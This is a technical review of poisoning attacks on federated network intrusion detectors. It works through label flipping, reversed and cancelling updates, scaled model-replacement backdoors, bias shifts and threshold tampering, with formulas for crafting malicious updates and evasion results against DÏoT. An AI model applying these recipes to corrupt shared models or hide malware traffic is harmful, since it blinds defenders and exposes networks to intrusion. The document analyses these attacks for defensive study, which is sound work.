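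The formula also assumes that the model can represent a different probability for each kind of traffic. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) estimates how often labels are wrong with a method that similarly assumes the model is flexible enough to learn the probabilities of the corrupted labels accurately. A simple linear detector may be unable to flag one thermostat without also flagging other devices, or it may fail to learn the flipped labels at all.

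For such a model, class imbalance can make a small poisoning attack much worse. Suppose eight clients have 1,000 packets each, 95% of them benign, and one client flips its 950 benign labels. The training data then contain 1,350 packets labelled as attacks, of which 950, or 70%, are benign. A model that learns only a rough picture of each class will base its picture of an attack mostly on benign traffic. Flipping the client's attack labels to benign has no comparable effect, because it adds only 50 attacks to 7,600 genuine benign packets.

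Engineers often compensate for rare attacks by giving attack examples more weight in the loss. With 95% benign data, a factor of 19 would balance the two classes. If the server fixes this factor before training, every benign packet flipped to "attack" also counts 19 times. Among clearly benign packets, the one-eighth with flipped labels have 73% of the weight (0.125 × 19 = 2.375, against 0.875 for the rest). The model therefore learns an attack probability of 0.73 for all clearly benign packets. At a threshold of 0.5, one malicious client in eight is enough to make the model flag all benign traffic.

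### How flipped labels damaged image classifiers

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tested label flipping on images of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They spread the training images evenly over 50 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients, each client trained for one pass through its data, and the server averaged the resulting models with equal weights. The malicious clients relabelled all their images of one class as another, such as dogs as cats.

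They report recall for the relabelled class, the share of dogs that the model still recognises as dogs. If the relabelled class were benign traffic and the new label were "attack", this recall would be the true negative rate, and each percentage point lost would add a percentage point to the false alarm rate.

| Share of clients that relabelled dogs as cats | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
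| Loss of recall for dogs, in percentage points | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 |

When 20 of the 50 clients (40%) were malicious, the model no longer recognised any dogs. By the formula, it should still have classified an image as a dog if an honest model assigned a probability of at least 83% to dog and the rest to cat. The small number of clients per round probably explains part of the difference. Malicious clients would have been the majority of the five selected in about three rounds in ten.

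The label flips mostly affected the two classes involved. With 10% malicious clients, recall for the relabelled CIFAR-10 class fell by about 6 points in all three pairs tested (for dogs, 6.1 points in this comparison and 7.9 in the table above). Recall for the class whose label the attackers used rose by 1.6 to 3 points, and recall for all the other classes together changed by at most 0.34 points. A detector poisoned in the same way would raise more false alarms and catch slightly more attacks, as the formula implies.

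The formula also suggests that traffic near the threshold changes sides first, so the classes a model already confuses might be the easiest targets. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, relabelled the digit 5 as 8 because their untampered model already mistook many fives for eights. But Tolpegin and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Relabelling airplanes as birds often did more harm than relabelling dogs as cats, even though the untampered model had mistaken only 16 airplanes for birds, compared with 200 dogs for cats. Existing errors may be a poor guide because they show how many images are already over the threshold, not how many are just short of it.

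Timing made a large difference. When the malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, recall dropped and then recovered, and the final model was usually as good as one trained without them. The model recovers because, once the false labels stop, training corrects the largest errors fastest. A benign flow with a predicted attack probability of 0.9, for example, produces a derivative of 0.9 at every honest client that has it.

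When the attack started after round 75, the outcome depended on the last few rounds. Recall for the relabelled class was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST if the final round included at least one malicious client than if it included none. One malicious client among five selected makes up 20% of that round, even if only 10% of all clients are malicious. In a federation of a few organisations that all take part in every round, the attacker's share would stay constant, and the model would have no clean rounds in which to recover.

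### Does averaging dilute flipped labels?

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* that averaging could cancel the effect of data poisoning entirely. In their experiment, ten clients took part in every round, and one malicious client tried to make the global model misclassify a chosen clothing image. It added 1,000 copies of the image with the wrong label to its training data, but this did not change how the global model classified the image. The researchers attribute this to the averaging, which scales down the malicious client's update.

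This is weaker evidence against the thermostat example than it seems. Although the malicious client had all of the many wrongly labelled copies of the image, the nine honest clients had correctly labelled images of similar clothes. A network that had learned from those would tend to classify the chosen image the same way. A device with distinctive traffic has fewer similar examples, so the experiment is better evidence about attacks on single flows than about attacks on a whole type of device.

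In their 2026 review of data problems in federated learning, Nguyen and colleagues call label flipping simple but effective, but note that averaging may dilute wrongly labelled data. They cite the experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues for the dilution and add no new measurement.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested dilution on a much larger scale. They simulated 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with the server picking 25 or 50 per round, and used attacks meant to lower accuracy on all inputs. They consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for the share of clients whose data an attacker can poison. At that share, label flipping under plain averaging lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on a dataset of shopping records. For handwritten characters, they report a loss of 2 percentage points in one part of the paper and about 5 in another. Even these losses required each malicious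 client to have 20,000 or 50,000 poisoned samples, while an honest client had about 20 characters or 50 CIFAR-10 images.

They attribute the small losses to how the server selects clients. With 34 malicious clients among 34,000 and 50 selected per round, only about one round in twenty includes a malicious client. The model can recover during the many clean rounds, as it did after Tolpegin and colleagues' early attacks. A vendor that trains a detector on thousands of home gateways might have this protection, but eight companies that all take part in every round would not.

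Shejwalkar and colleagues report that data poisoning had no impact on federations of organisations, even under plain averaging. In their example, 50 organisations each collect data from up to 50 users, and 50 users in total are malicious, either one in each organisation or all in the same one. If all 50 are in one organisation and every organisation has the same weight, $a$ is 1/50. The formula then gives clearly benign traffic a probability of 0.02, which is too low to cause alarms even at a threshold of 0.1.

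That reassurance depends on the server weighting all clients equally. Shejwalkar and colleagues let each malicious user supply up to 100 times the average amount of data, and they assume that the server can't see how much data a client has. If the server weighted clients by their reported sample counts, as FedAvg does, the poisoned organisation would have 5,000 of every 7,450 samples, or 67% of the total weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues find that limiting how much data each client can contribute defends effectively against data poisoning.

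Their results also give little information about false alarms, because they measure overall accuracy and use the best value from any round. Using the best value can hide damage done near the end of training. Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. For example, when Tolpegin and colleagues' model stopped recognising dogs altogether, its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

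## How does a manipulated update change the global model, and which errors follow?

When the server uses plain averaging, one malicious client can set the global model's parameters to any values, and so cause false alarms, missed intrusions or both. But the two simplest attacks, which reverse the training or erase the model, tend to leave a model that flags either all traffic or none, and the attacker doesn't choose which.

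### One client can outweigh all the others

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted sum of updates withstands even one participant that can send anything. Let $V_k$ be the update of client $k$ and $\lambda_k$ its weight, which can be any number except zero. If client $K$ wants the result to be $U$, it sends

$$V_K=\frac{1}{\lambda_K}\Bigl(U-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\lambda_k V_k\Bigr)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k V_k=U$$

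The client subtracts the other clients' weighted contributions from the global value it wants, then divides by its own weight because the averaging will multiply its update by that weight. In the earlier example of three clients with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the two larger ones returned 0.2 and 0.4 for one parameter, contributing 0.24 in total. To make the global value −2, the smallest client would send (−2 − 0.24) / 0.1 = −22.4. The algebra is the same for FedAvg and for an unweighted average.

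The proof assumes that the malicious client knows what the others will send. A real gateway or company would normally have to guess, and any error in its guess of their total contribution makes the result miss the target by the same amount. This error is likely to be small late in training, when the honest clients' changes mostly cancel out.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server could set the malicious client's weight to zero, but it would first have to identify that client. The conference version of their paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists causes of arbitrary updates besides attacks, including software bugs and biased local data. For example, a bug that multiplied one company's parameters by a thousand could ruin a shared detector as thoroughly as an attack.

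### Reversing the training

In the gradient factor attack of Rey and colleagues, each malicious client multiplies its gradient by a negative factor $c$. With $K$ clients, of which $m$ are malicious, they choose the factor so that the average training step goes backwards:

$$\frac{1}{K}(K-m+c\,m)=-1\quad\Rightarrow\quad c=1-\frac{2K}{m}$$

For one attacker among eight clients, $c$ is −15. If every client has the same gradient $g$, the seven honest clients contribute $7g$ and the malicious one contributes $cg=-15g$. The mean is $-8g/8=-g$, so the global model takes a full step in the opposite direction.

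Rey and colleagues say the attacker could use any negative factor. But by the same calculation, one attacker with a factor between −7 and 0 would only slow training, because the mean step would still point in the right direction. At exactly −7, training would stop.

When clients have different traffic, their gradients differ too, and the malicious client can only reverse its own. Let $g_h$ be the mean gradient of the seven honest clients and $g_m$ the gradient that the malicious client computes before multiplying it. For a small step, the honest clients' loss rises only if

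$$g_h\cdot g_m>\tfrac{7}{15}\,\|g_h\|^2$$

The malicious client's gradient therefore has to point at least partly in the same direction as the honest one. If the malicious client's device behaves unlike all the others, the attack may do little harm to them. Rey and colleagues report large differences between runs, which they attribute to the random choice of the malicious client.

### Why reversed training leaves a constant predictor

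The gradient factor attack, like flipping all labels, is meant to reduce accuracy to zero. In Rey and colleagues' tests, one client using this attack consistently produced a model that predicted the same class for every input instead. A calculation with the logistic loss suggests why.

Suppose 95% of the training flows are benign. Take one typical benign flow, with features $x_b$ and attack probability $p_b$, and one typical attack, with features $x_a$ and attack probability $p_a$. All features lie between 0 and 1, and each list includes a constant 1 for the bias, the number that the classifier adds to every score. A reversed step changes the parameters of a linear classifier by

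$$\Delta w=\eta\,\bigl[\,0.95\,p_b\,x_b-0.05\,(1-p_a)\,x_a\,\bigr]$$

A detector that has started to classify every flow the same way becomes more extreme. If it flags everything, both probabilities are close to 1 and the second term is nearly zero, so no parameter falls appreciably and the scores of all flows rise further. If it flags nothing, both probabilities are close to 0 and the first term is nearly zero, so all scores fall further.

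The detector that is wrong about everything is less stable. It has $p_b$ near 1 and $p_a$ near 0, and a reversed step raises the score of an attack whenever

$$x_a\cdot x_b>\frac{\|x_a\|^2}{19}$$

This holds unless benign and attack traffic have very little in common. Attack scores then rise along with the scores of benign flows, until the detector flags both.

Whether scores rise or fall depends on the training data and on the state of the model when the poisoning begins. An untrained model might give every flow a probability of about 0.5. The benign term then has 19 times the weight of the attack term, so most scores rise and the model flags everything. In the original N-BaIoT data, where 92% of samples are attacks, the attack term would outweigh the benign term and the same model would probably flag nothing.

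Training stops where the two terms cancel, which leaves a fully trained detector balanced between flagging nothing and flagging everything. If the next batch happens to contain more attack packets than usual, reversed training with a factor of −15 lowers the bias and can push the detector towards flagging nothing. With the same factor, a batch with fewer attack packets than usual can push it towards flagging everything.

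In networks with hidden layers, large parameters in one layer enlarge the gradients in others, so reversed training may also produce values too large for the computer to store. The output can then become "not a number", a special value for which every "greater than" comparison is false. A program that raises an alarm when the probability is greater than a threshold would never raise one.

On test data that are 95% benign, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of about 0.10, while one that flags nothing has an F1 of 0. Operators would probably notice the constant alarms within minutes. They might take much longer to notice a detector that never raises an alarm, because they would expect the same silence if nobody were attacking the network.

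### Erasing the model

In the model cancelling attack, the malicious clients return a negative multiple of the current global model. Rey and colleagues choose the multiple $c$ so that the old parameters add up to zero:

$$K-m+c\,m=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad c=1-\frac{K}{m}$$

One attacker among eight clients returns $-7w_t$. Each honest client returns $w_t+\delta_k$, where $\delta_k$ is the change from its latest training, so the server gets

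$$w_{t+1}=\frac{1}{8}\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{7}(w_t+\delta_k)-7w_t\Bigr)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{7}\delta_k$$

Everything the global model had learned before this round is gone, and only the latest honest changes remain. These are the factors for both attacks with eight clients:

| Malicious clients | Gradient factor | Check | Cancelling factor | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15 | (7 − 15) / 8 = −1 | −7 | 7 − 7 = 0 |
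| 2 | −7 | (6 − 14) / 8 = −1 | −3 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| 3 | −13/3 | (5 − 13) / 8 = −1 | −5/3 | 5 − 5 = 0 |

For three malicious clients, Rey and colleagues print a cancelling factor of −5/2, but their formula gives −5/3. With −5/2, the old model's parameters would remain in the average, multiplied by (5 − 7.5) / 8 ≈ −0.31, instead of cancelling out. This may be only a misprint, but if the experiments used the printed value, the test with three attackers measured a somewhat different attack than the formula describes.

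A classifier whose parameters are all close to zero gives every flow a raw score near 0 and a probability near 0.5. The latest honest step then decides whether the probability is just above or just below 0.5. If 95% of the data are benign, the mean derivative $p-y$ is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, so the step lowers the scores slightly. If 92% are attacks, the mean derivative is −0.42 and the step raises them. The error that results therefore depends on the class balance of the training data and on the operators' alarm threshold:

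| Training data | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% benign | flags everything | flags nothing | flags nothing |
| 92% attack | flags everything | flags everything | flags nothing |

Hidden layers make this outcome more likely. If all of a network's parameters are zero, its hidden layers output zero, and the gradient is zero for every parameter except the output bias. Training by honest clients can then change only that bias, which shifts every flow's score by the same amount.

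The damage also depends on how much honest clients train between rounds. In Rey and colleagues' poisoning experiments, each client sent its model after a single batch of 64 packets, so the attack left almost nothing of the global model. Suppose instead that the honest clients of a linear detector train to completion in every round and reach an average of $w^*$. If one of eight clients cancels the current global model in each round, the global model settles where $w=\tfrac{7}{8}(w^*-w)$, which is $\tfrac{7}{15}w^*$. Multiplying all parameters by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any score, so at a threshold of 0.5 the detector would make the same decisions as without the attack. At a threshold of 0.1, however, a benign flow with a score of −4 would become a false alarm, because its score would move to −1.9 and its predicted probability of being malicious would rise from 0.018 to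 0.13.

### Boosting and model replacement

Two groups showed in 2018 that an attacker can also replace the global model with one of its own choosing. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, first trained a malicious client on backdoored data and let it send the result unchanged. Averaging cancelled most of the client's contribution, and the global model soon forgot the backdoor. They then scaled up the update to make up for the averaging. If $X$ is the model that the attacker wants and all $K$ clients have equal weight, the malicious client sends $w_t+K(X-w_t)$, and the server gets

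$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{1}{K}\Bigl(K(X-w_t)+\sum_{\text{honest}}\delta_k\Bigr)=X+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{honest}}\delta_k$$

This is Blanchard and colleagues' construction, with the attacker guessing that the honest clients' changes add up to zero. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call it model replacement and note that it works best when the global model is close to convergence, because the guess is then nearly right.

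The factor equals the number of clients only if the server replaces its model with the plain average of all the clients' models. In the scheme of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server selects some of the clients each round and multiplies their combined change by a global learning rate. The right factor is then the total number of clients divided by that rate. This came to 100 in both of their experiments, one with 100 clients classifying images and the other with about 80,000 clients predicting the next word in a sentence.

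In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, one malicious client that sent a manipulated update in a single round raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without changing accuracy on the main task. Poisoned data alone failed to plant the backdoor in one round. In word prediction over repeated rounds, reaching 50% accuracy on the backdoor took 8 malicious clients sending manipulated updates, compared with 400 using only poisoned data.

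*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* describes a similar method called explicit boosting. The malicious client trains towards a wrong label for a chosen input, then multiplies the resulting change by $1/\alpha_m$, where $\alpha_m$ is the client's weight in the average. With ten equal clients, the factor is 10. After three rounds, the global model confidently classified a picture of a sandal as a sneaker but still did well on the validation data. In the same study, data poisoning without boosting failed.

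Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the effect of this kind of boosting fades quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round. This requirement seriously limits an attacker among thousands of phones, but much less in a federation of eight companies, where every client normally takes part in every round.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic than sending backdoored updates over several rounds, because replacement assumes a more powerful attacker. This objection is fair for a population of phones but applies less to a malicious company, which already controls its own training software.

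A server that inspects individual updates has a good chance of noticing a boosted one. In the sandal experiment, the malicious client's model was much less accurate on validation data than the global model, and the statistics of its update differed from those of honest updates. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that checking either property could reveal plain boosting, though standard federated learning checks neither.

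### Attacks that choose the error

$X$ can be any model, not only a backdoored one. An attacker could train $X$ on flipped labels, which determine the kind of error, and then scale the update so that the error remains after averaging.

*FedMADE* (Sun, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested label flipping combined with model scaling on a federated intrusion detector with 63 clients, each holding the traffic of one device. About three clients (5%) were compromised. They relabelled benign traffic as attacks in one version of the attack, and attacks as benign in another. They then multiplied all the parameters of their models by a factor between 5 and 40 before sending them. Under plain averaging, the detector lost accuracy on the class whose labels had been flipped, much as it did under label flipping alone.

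This scaling differs from model replacement because it multiplies the whole model instead of only the change. If all clients have equal weight, a model multiplied by 20 counts as much as 20 unscaled copies. With 60 honest clients, three malicious clients scaling by 5 have the influence of 15 clients, or 20% of the total. At a factor of 40, they have the influence of 120, or 67%. The global model's parameters also become up to 2.9 times too large. This increase alone wouldn't change a linear detector's decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but it would push all probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

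An attacker can also choose the error without training on any data, by changing only the output bias. Because the classifier adds this number to every raw score, a higher bias makes all traffic look more like an attack, and a lower one makes it look more benign. A shift of 5 in either direction has these effects:

| Flow | Raw score | Probability before | Bias raised by 5 | Bias lowered by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
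| Very clearly benign | −6 | 0.002 | 0.27 | 0.00002 |
| Clearly benign | −4 | 0.018 | 0.73 | 0.0001 |
| Clear attack | +4 | 0.982 | 0.9999 | 0.27 |
| Very clear attack | +6 | 0.998 | 0.99998 | 0.73 |

At a threshold of 0.5, raising the bias by 5 makes the detector flag the benign flow with a score of −4. It misses no additional attacks, because every score goes up. Lowering the bias by 5 makes it miss the attack with a score of +4 and removes some existing false alarms. The flows at −6 and +6 stay on the correct side of the threshold in both cases, so the detector still doesn't give every flow the same label.

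Flipping labels has a much weaker effect than shifting the bias when the clients have similar traffic. By the earlier formula, one client in eight that flips all its benign labels can raise the predicted attack probability for clearly benign traffic only to 0.125. The shifted bias raises it from 0.018 to 0.73 in a single round.

If one client in eight is malicious, it has to send a bias 40 higher than the current one to raise the global bias by 5, since 40/8 = 5. Honest training could hardly produce such a change. The derivative $p-y$ is never larger than 1 in size, so a step of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 can change the bias by at most 0.1. A shift of 40 would take at least 400 steps in which the model was completely wrong about every flow. A server that inspects individual updates would easily notice such an update.

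If the attacker stops after one round, honest training corrects the error. Suppose 95% of the traffic consists of benign flows whose score the attack raised from −4 to +1, and the honest clients change only the bias, at a learning rate of 0.1. After about 17 steps, the score falls below 0, which corresponds to a probability below the alarm threshold of 0.5, and the false alarms stop. Clients that train for a few hundred steps between rounds would correct the error within one round, while clients that send an update after every batch would need about 17 rounds. The false alarms would last longer if the malicious client repeated the shift, or if the server stopped training right after the attack and deployed that model.

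## What does poisoning do to a detector trained only on normal traffic?

An anomaly detector has no labels to flip, so an attacker poisons its training data by slipping attack traffic into the records that clients assume are normal. The detector learns to accept that traffic and misses intrusions, while false alarms stay about the same or become rarer. An attacker who wanted false alarms would do better to tamper with the alarm threshold, at least in systems where clients help to set it.

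### Attack traffic in the normal data

A gateway that trains an anomaly detector records its devices' traffic and treats all of it as benign. Malware on one of those devices can therefore add to the training data even while the gateway works as intended.

Honest clients can counteract flipped labels with their own correctly labelled traffic, but they offer less protection when the detector is trained only on normal traffic. They have no examples of the attack, so their training does little to make it look abnormal. The attacker's main obstacle is that averaging the clients' updates dilutes the poisoned one.

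DÏoT, a detector for home gateways that Nguyen and colleagues described in 2018, treats a packet as anomalous if its model gives the packet a probability below 1%. Suppose that 5% of the training packets that follow a certain sequence are malware packets of a single kind, and that the model learns this share exactly. It then gives the malware packet a probability of 5%, so DÏoT treats the packet as normal. The benign packets that can follow the same sequence each lose a twentieth of their probability, for example from 90% to 85.5%. Only a benign packet that had a probability between 1% and about 1.05% would become anomalous, and DÏoT doesn't raise an alarm over a few such packets. Misleading a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 takes much more poisoned traffic, because the attacker has to supply over half of the traffic of the kind in question.

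An autoencoder that trains on attack packets learns to reconstruct them, so their reconstruction errors shrink. If attack packets also get into the separate data that a client uses to set its alarm threshold, they raise the threshold. For example, if a client's benign packets have a mean error of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.04, a threshold set at the mean plus one standard deviation is 0.10. If 5% of the packets in that data are attacks with an error of 1, the mean rises to 0.107 and the standard deviation to 0.209, so the threshold becomes 0.32. Averaging it with the 0.10 thresholds of seven honest clients gives a shared threshold of 0.13. The detector then misses more attacks at every client and raises fewer false alarms.

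Widening what counts as normal can have a similar effect without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues gave each client a small random sample of traffic and increased the number of clients from 2 to 15. The false alarm rate fell by 21 percentage points, to zero, and the detection rate fell by 3 points. More clients provided more examples of normal behaviour, so the model classified more benign traffic as normal, along with slightly more attack traffic.

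### An attack on DÏoT

Three of DÏoT's designers later helped attack it. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) assumed that the attacker controlled some household devices but none of the gateways.

A DÏoT gateway identifies a new device's type, downloads the model for that type and trains it on the device's packets. Each packet has a symbol that stands for its combination of seven properties, such as direction, length and protocol, and the model predicts each symbol from the previous 20. Without poisoning, the system detected 95.6% of the traffic from Mirai, malware that takes over household devices and uses them to flood websites with traffic.

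DÏoT's design relies on gateways being secure and on new devices staying free of malware long enough for the system to learn their normal behaviour. This period may be short, since the model for one pair of smart plugs needed less than 25 hours of traffic to stop raising false alarms. But DÏoT keeps retraining its models, so a device that was clean at first can contribute malware traffic later. A gateway discards traffic that its current model recognises as anomalous, so the attacker has to add malicious packets gradually and in small amounts.

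Nguyen and colleagues used benign traffic from 46 devices, 18 in a smart home and 28 in an office. The attack traffic came from five devices infected with Mirai and covered 13 kinds of activity, including infection, scanning for new victims and flooding. For each device type, the researchers divided the benign traffic among simulated gateways, giving each about 3,000 packets. The attacker knew how the system worked and had compromised devices behind fewer than half of the gateways.

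They reported two measures. Backdoor accuracy is the share of malicious samples that the detector passes as normal. Main task accuracy, or the true negative rate, is the share of benign samples that it correctly passes. In the slides for their talk, *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection System*, they explain that malware traffic raises no alerts at 100% backdoor accuracy, and benign traffic raises none at 100% main task accuracy.

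When 20 of 100 gateways had compromised devices behind them, the detector let through all the targeted attack traffic and still raised no false alarms. The attack did not fully succeed when only 5% of gateways had compromised devices, but the detector still classified all benign traffic correctly.

The tested defences did not stop the attack. One of them, which limits the size of updates and adds random noise, also caused false alarms. At the highest noise level, main task accuracy fell to 94.2%, so the detector flagged 5.8% of benign traffic. The original DÏoT paper estimated that a false alarm rate of 0.67% would have meant about eight alarms a day in its trial with 14 household devices. If the two rates are comparable, 5.8% would mean about 70 a day.

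The result for 20% of gateways comes from one product, the Netatmo weather station, although the study used 46 devices. Other devices might need a larger or smaller share of gateways. The separate models help an attacker, because only gateways with the same type of device contribute to its model. If 500 homes in a much larger federation had that weather station, 20% would be 100 homes. The attacker could also connect their own devices.

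### The source of the false alarm claim

This experiment is the only evidence that Mármol Campos and colleagues cite for their warning about false alarms, but it measured missed attacks, and the poisoning caused no false alarms. The poisoning also targeted an anomaly detector, whereas their own detector is a classifier.

The study by Rey and colleagues, which they mention in their next sentence, was a more suitable source. Its account of benign-to-attack flipping fits the warning, but only as a possibility, because Rey and colleagues didn't test that attack on its own.

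The warning may still be right, at least for classifiers, but evidence that an anomaly detector misses intrusions is not evidence of false alarms.

### Infected devices in a 2026 experiment

Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026), in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, studied a similar problem without a deliberate attacker. They point out that a gateway may already have infected devices when it starts collecting training data, so malware traffic can get into the normal data by accident. Their detector, Deep SVDD, uses a neural network to map normal flows close to a central point. The further a flow lands from that point, the more anomalous it is.

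They simulated 100 gateways and gave about 20 of them training data that were half attack traffic, which made 10% of all training samples anomalous. They then measured F1 on three public datasets:

| Training | ToN_IoT | NF-UQ-NIDS | IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, pooled in one place | 0.973 | 0.831 | 0.876 |
| Contaminated data, pooled in one place | 0.925 | 0.797 | 0.590 |
| Contaminated data, federated with plain averaging | 0.948 | 0.779 | 0.630 |
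| Contaminated data, federated, suspicious clients excluded | 0.969 | 0.838 | 0.823 |

Contamination lowered F1 on all three datasets, by 0.025 on ToN_IoT and by 0.246 on IDS2018 under plain averaging. On two of the three datasets, federated training did better than pooling the same contaminated data, which fits the idea that averaging dilutes the influence of a minority of clients. Excluding suspicious clients recovered most or all of the lost F1.

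Missed attacks and false alarms both lower F1, so F1 alone can't show which of them increased. The researchers' explanation is that such models learn malicious behaviour as normal, which would mean missed intrusions. One of their variants provides some support for this. It compares the radius of the sphere that each client's model fits around its training data, and excludes the group of clients with the larger radii. On ToN_IoT, this separated contaminated clients from clean ones almost perfectly, so contamination seemed to widen the region that the models treated as normal. Radius separated the clients less reliably on the other two datasets.

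The scores are also somewhat optimistic because they come from the round with the best test result in each run, which operators couldn't identify without labelled data. Differences in clients' normal traffic, which the researchers left for future work, could make a contaminated client harder to recognise.

Accidental infection would rarely reach 20% of gateways. Kamiguchi and Nishio cite a Nokia report of a 2% monthly infection rate in residential networks. In a system like DÏoT, however, malware that exploits a single product could reach 20% of the gateways serving that product while infecting a far smaller share of all households.

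### Lowering the alarm threshold

An attacker can cause false alarms by making benign traffic look more anomalous or by lowering the detection threshold. Rey and colleagues' autoencoder may be vulnerable to the second method because its clients help set the threshold. Even without an attacker, it flagged about 5% of benign packets from known devices and 7% to 8% from a new one. Rey and colleagues attacked only their classifier and left attacks on the autoencoder for future work, so the attacks described here are inferred from the autoencoder's design and use made-up numbers.

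In symbols, with $e_k$ for the reconstruction errors of client $k$ on the benign packets it has set aside, the shared threshold $T$ is the average of the thresholds $T_k$ that the $K$ clients report:

$$T_k=\operatorname{mean}(e_k)+\operatorname{std}(e_k),\qquad T=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}T_k$$

Suppose seven clients report 0.10 and a malicious one reports −0.70. The averaged threshold is then (7 × 0.10 − 0.70) / 8 = 0. A reconstruction error is a mean of squares, so it is never negative and almost never exactly zero, and every client would flag practically every packet. The attacker can do this without poisoning any data or changing the model's parameters.

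The server could easily prevent this extreme case by rejecting negative thresholds, which no honest client can produce. Suppose it accepts only values between 0 and 1. The malicious client's options then look like this:

| Eighth client's report | Shared threshold | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (honest) | 0.10 | the usual false alarm rate |
| −0.70 (without a check) | 0 | practically every packet causes an alarm |
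| 0 | 0.0875 | some extra false alarms |
| 1 | 0.2125 | fewer false alarms, more missed intrusions |

With the check in place, one client can lower the threshold by an eighth, from 0.10 to 0.0875, or more than double it, so it can hide intrusions more easily than it can cause false alarms. The lower threshold would add false alarms only for benign packets with errors between 0.0875 and 0.10. If errors followed a normal distribution, a threshold one standard deviation above the mean would flag 16% of benign packets. The measured rate was 5%, which suggests that most errors are small and a few are very large, so there may be few benign packets just below 0.10.

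A malicious client could also attack the autoencoder's parameters, for example by reversing its training so that it reconstructs everything badly. This can turn a classifier into a constant predictor that flags all traffic. The autoencoder's threshold offers some protection against that outcome, because honest clients calculate it from the errors of the damaged model. When those errors grow, so does the threshold. By Cantelli's inequality, no more than half of any set of values can exceed their mean by at least one standard deviation:

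$$P(e\ge\mu+\sigma)\le\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the errors $e$ and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. A client that used its own threshold could therefore flag at most half of the benign packets it had set aside, however bad the model was. The averaged threshold doesn't give this guarantee, because a client whose errors were all above it would flag all its traffic.

DÏoT is not open to this kind of threshold tampering. Its designers set the 1% probability limit and the alarm rule in advance, so clients don't report any thresholds.

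### False minimum and maximum values

Rey and colleagues also have clients share the smallest and largest value of each traffic feature. Before training, the server takes the lowest minimum and the highest maximum from all the reports, and each client uses them to scale its data:

$$x'=\frac{x-x^{\min}}{x^{\max}-x^{\min}}$$

Averaging dilutes a false threshold, but a single false maximum becomes the shared maximum if it is higher than all the others. Suppose honest clients report packet sizes from 60 to 1,500 bytes. A packet of 1,060 bytes then scales to 1,000 / 1,440 = 0.69. If a malicious client reports a maximum of 144,060 bytes, the same packet scales to 1,000 / 144,000 = 0.007. All ordinary packet sizes now fall between 0 and 0.01, so the same reconstruction error in bytes becomes 100 times smaller after scaling, and 10,000 times smaller once the detector squares it.

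This attack would mostly cause missed intrusions. The autoencoder trains on the squeezed values, so packet size hardly affects the reconstruction error of benign or attack packets, and an intrusion detectable only by its packet sizes could go unnoticed. A malicious client can't narrow the range as long as honest clients report the true extremes.

False alarms could follow if someone corrected the wrong maximum without retraining the model. Suppose the attacker had inflated the ranges of all 115 features. The reconstruction errors during training would have been tiny, and so would the threshold. After the correction, a benign packet's scaled packet size might jump from 0.007 to 0.69, with similar jumps in its other features. The autoencoder would probably reconstruct these values badly because its training data contained none like them, so most benign packets could exceed the threshold. To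 avoid this, the operators would have to retrain the model and recalculate the threshold when they corrected the ranges.

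## How much harm has label flipping done in experiments on network traffic?

In experiments on network traffic, the harm from label flipping has ranged from negligible to severe. One federated detector lost at most 0.02 percentage points of accuracy when a client flipped its labels. Another misclassified 96% of its test traffic after a client flipped only 1% of its labels. The main results are mostly accuracies, which don't show whether the extra errors were false alarms or missed intrusions.

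### The same attack can do severe or slight harm

In a systematic study, *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025) found that the effects of label flipping on federated intrusion detectors range from severe to highly mitigated, depending on the dataset and hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes a client makes through its data. In an earlier conference paper, *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, the same researchers concluded that label flipping can do significant harm, especially when targeted.

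Busnel and Lavaur (2025), in *Federated Learning and Network Security*, call an attack "targeted" when it is aimed at a specific class, much as Rey and colleagues do. By the earlier formula, flipping only that class's labels might do more harm than flipping all labels, which leaves the detector's decisions unchanged at a threshold of 0.5 when clients have similar traffic.

The targeted class could be benign traffic or a type of attack, so this finding doesn't show that false alarms increase. Busnel and Lavaur mention false alarms only as a possibility, writing that attackers could "theoretically" use a manipulated detector to evade detection or cause alert fatigue.

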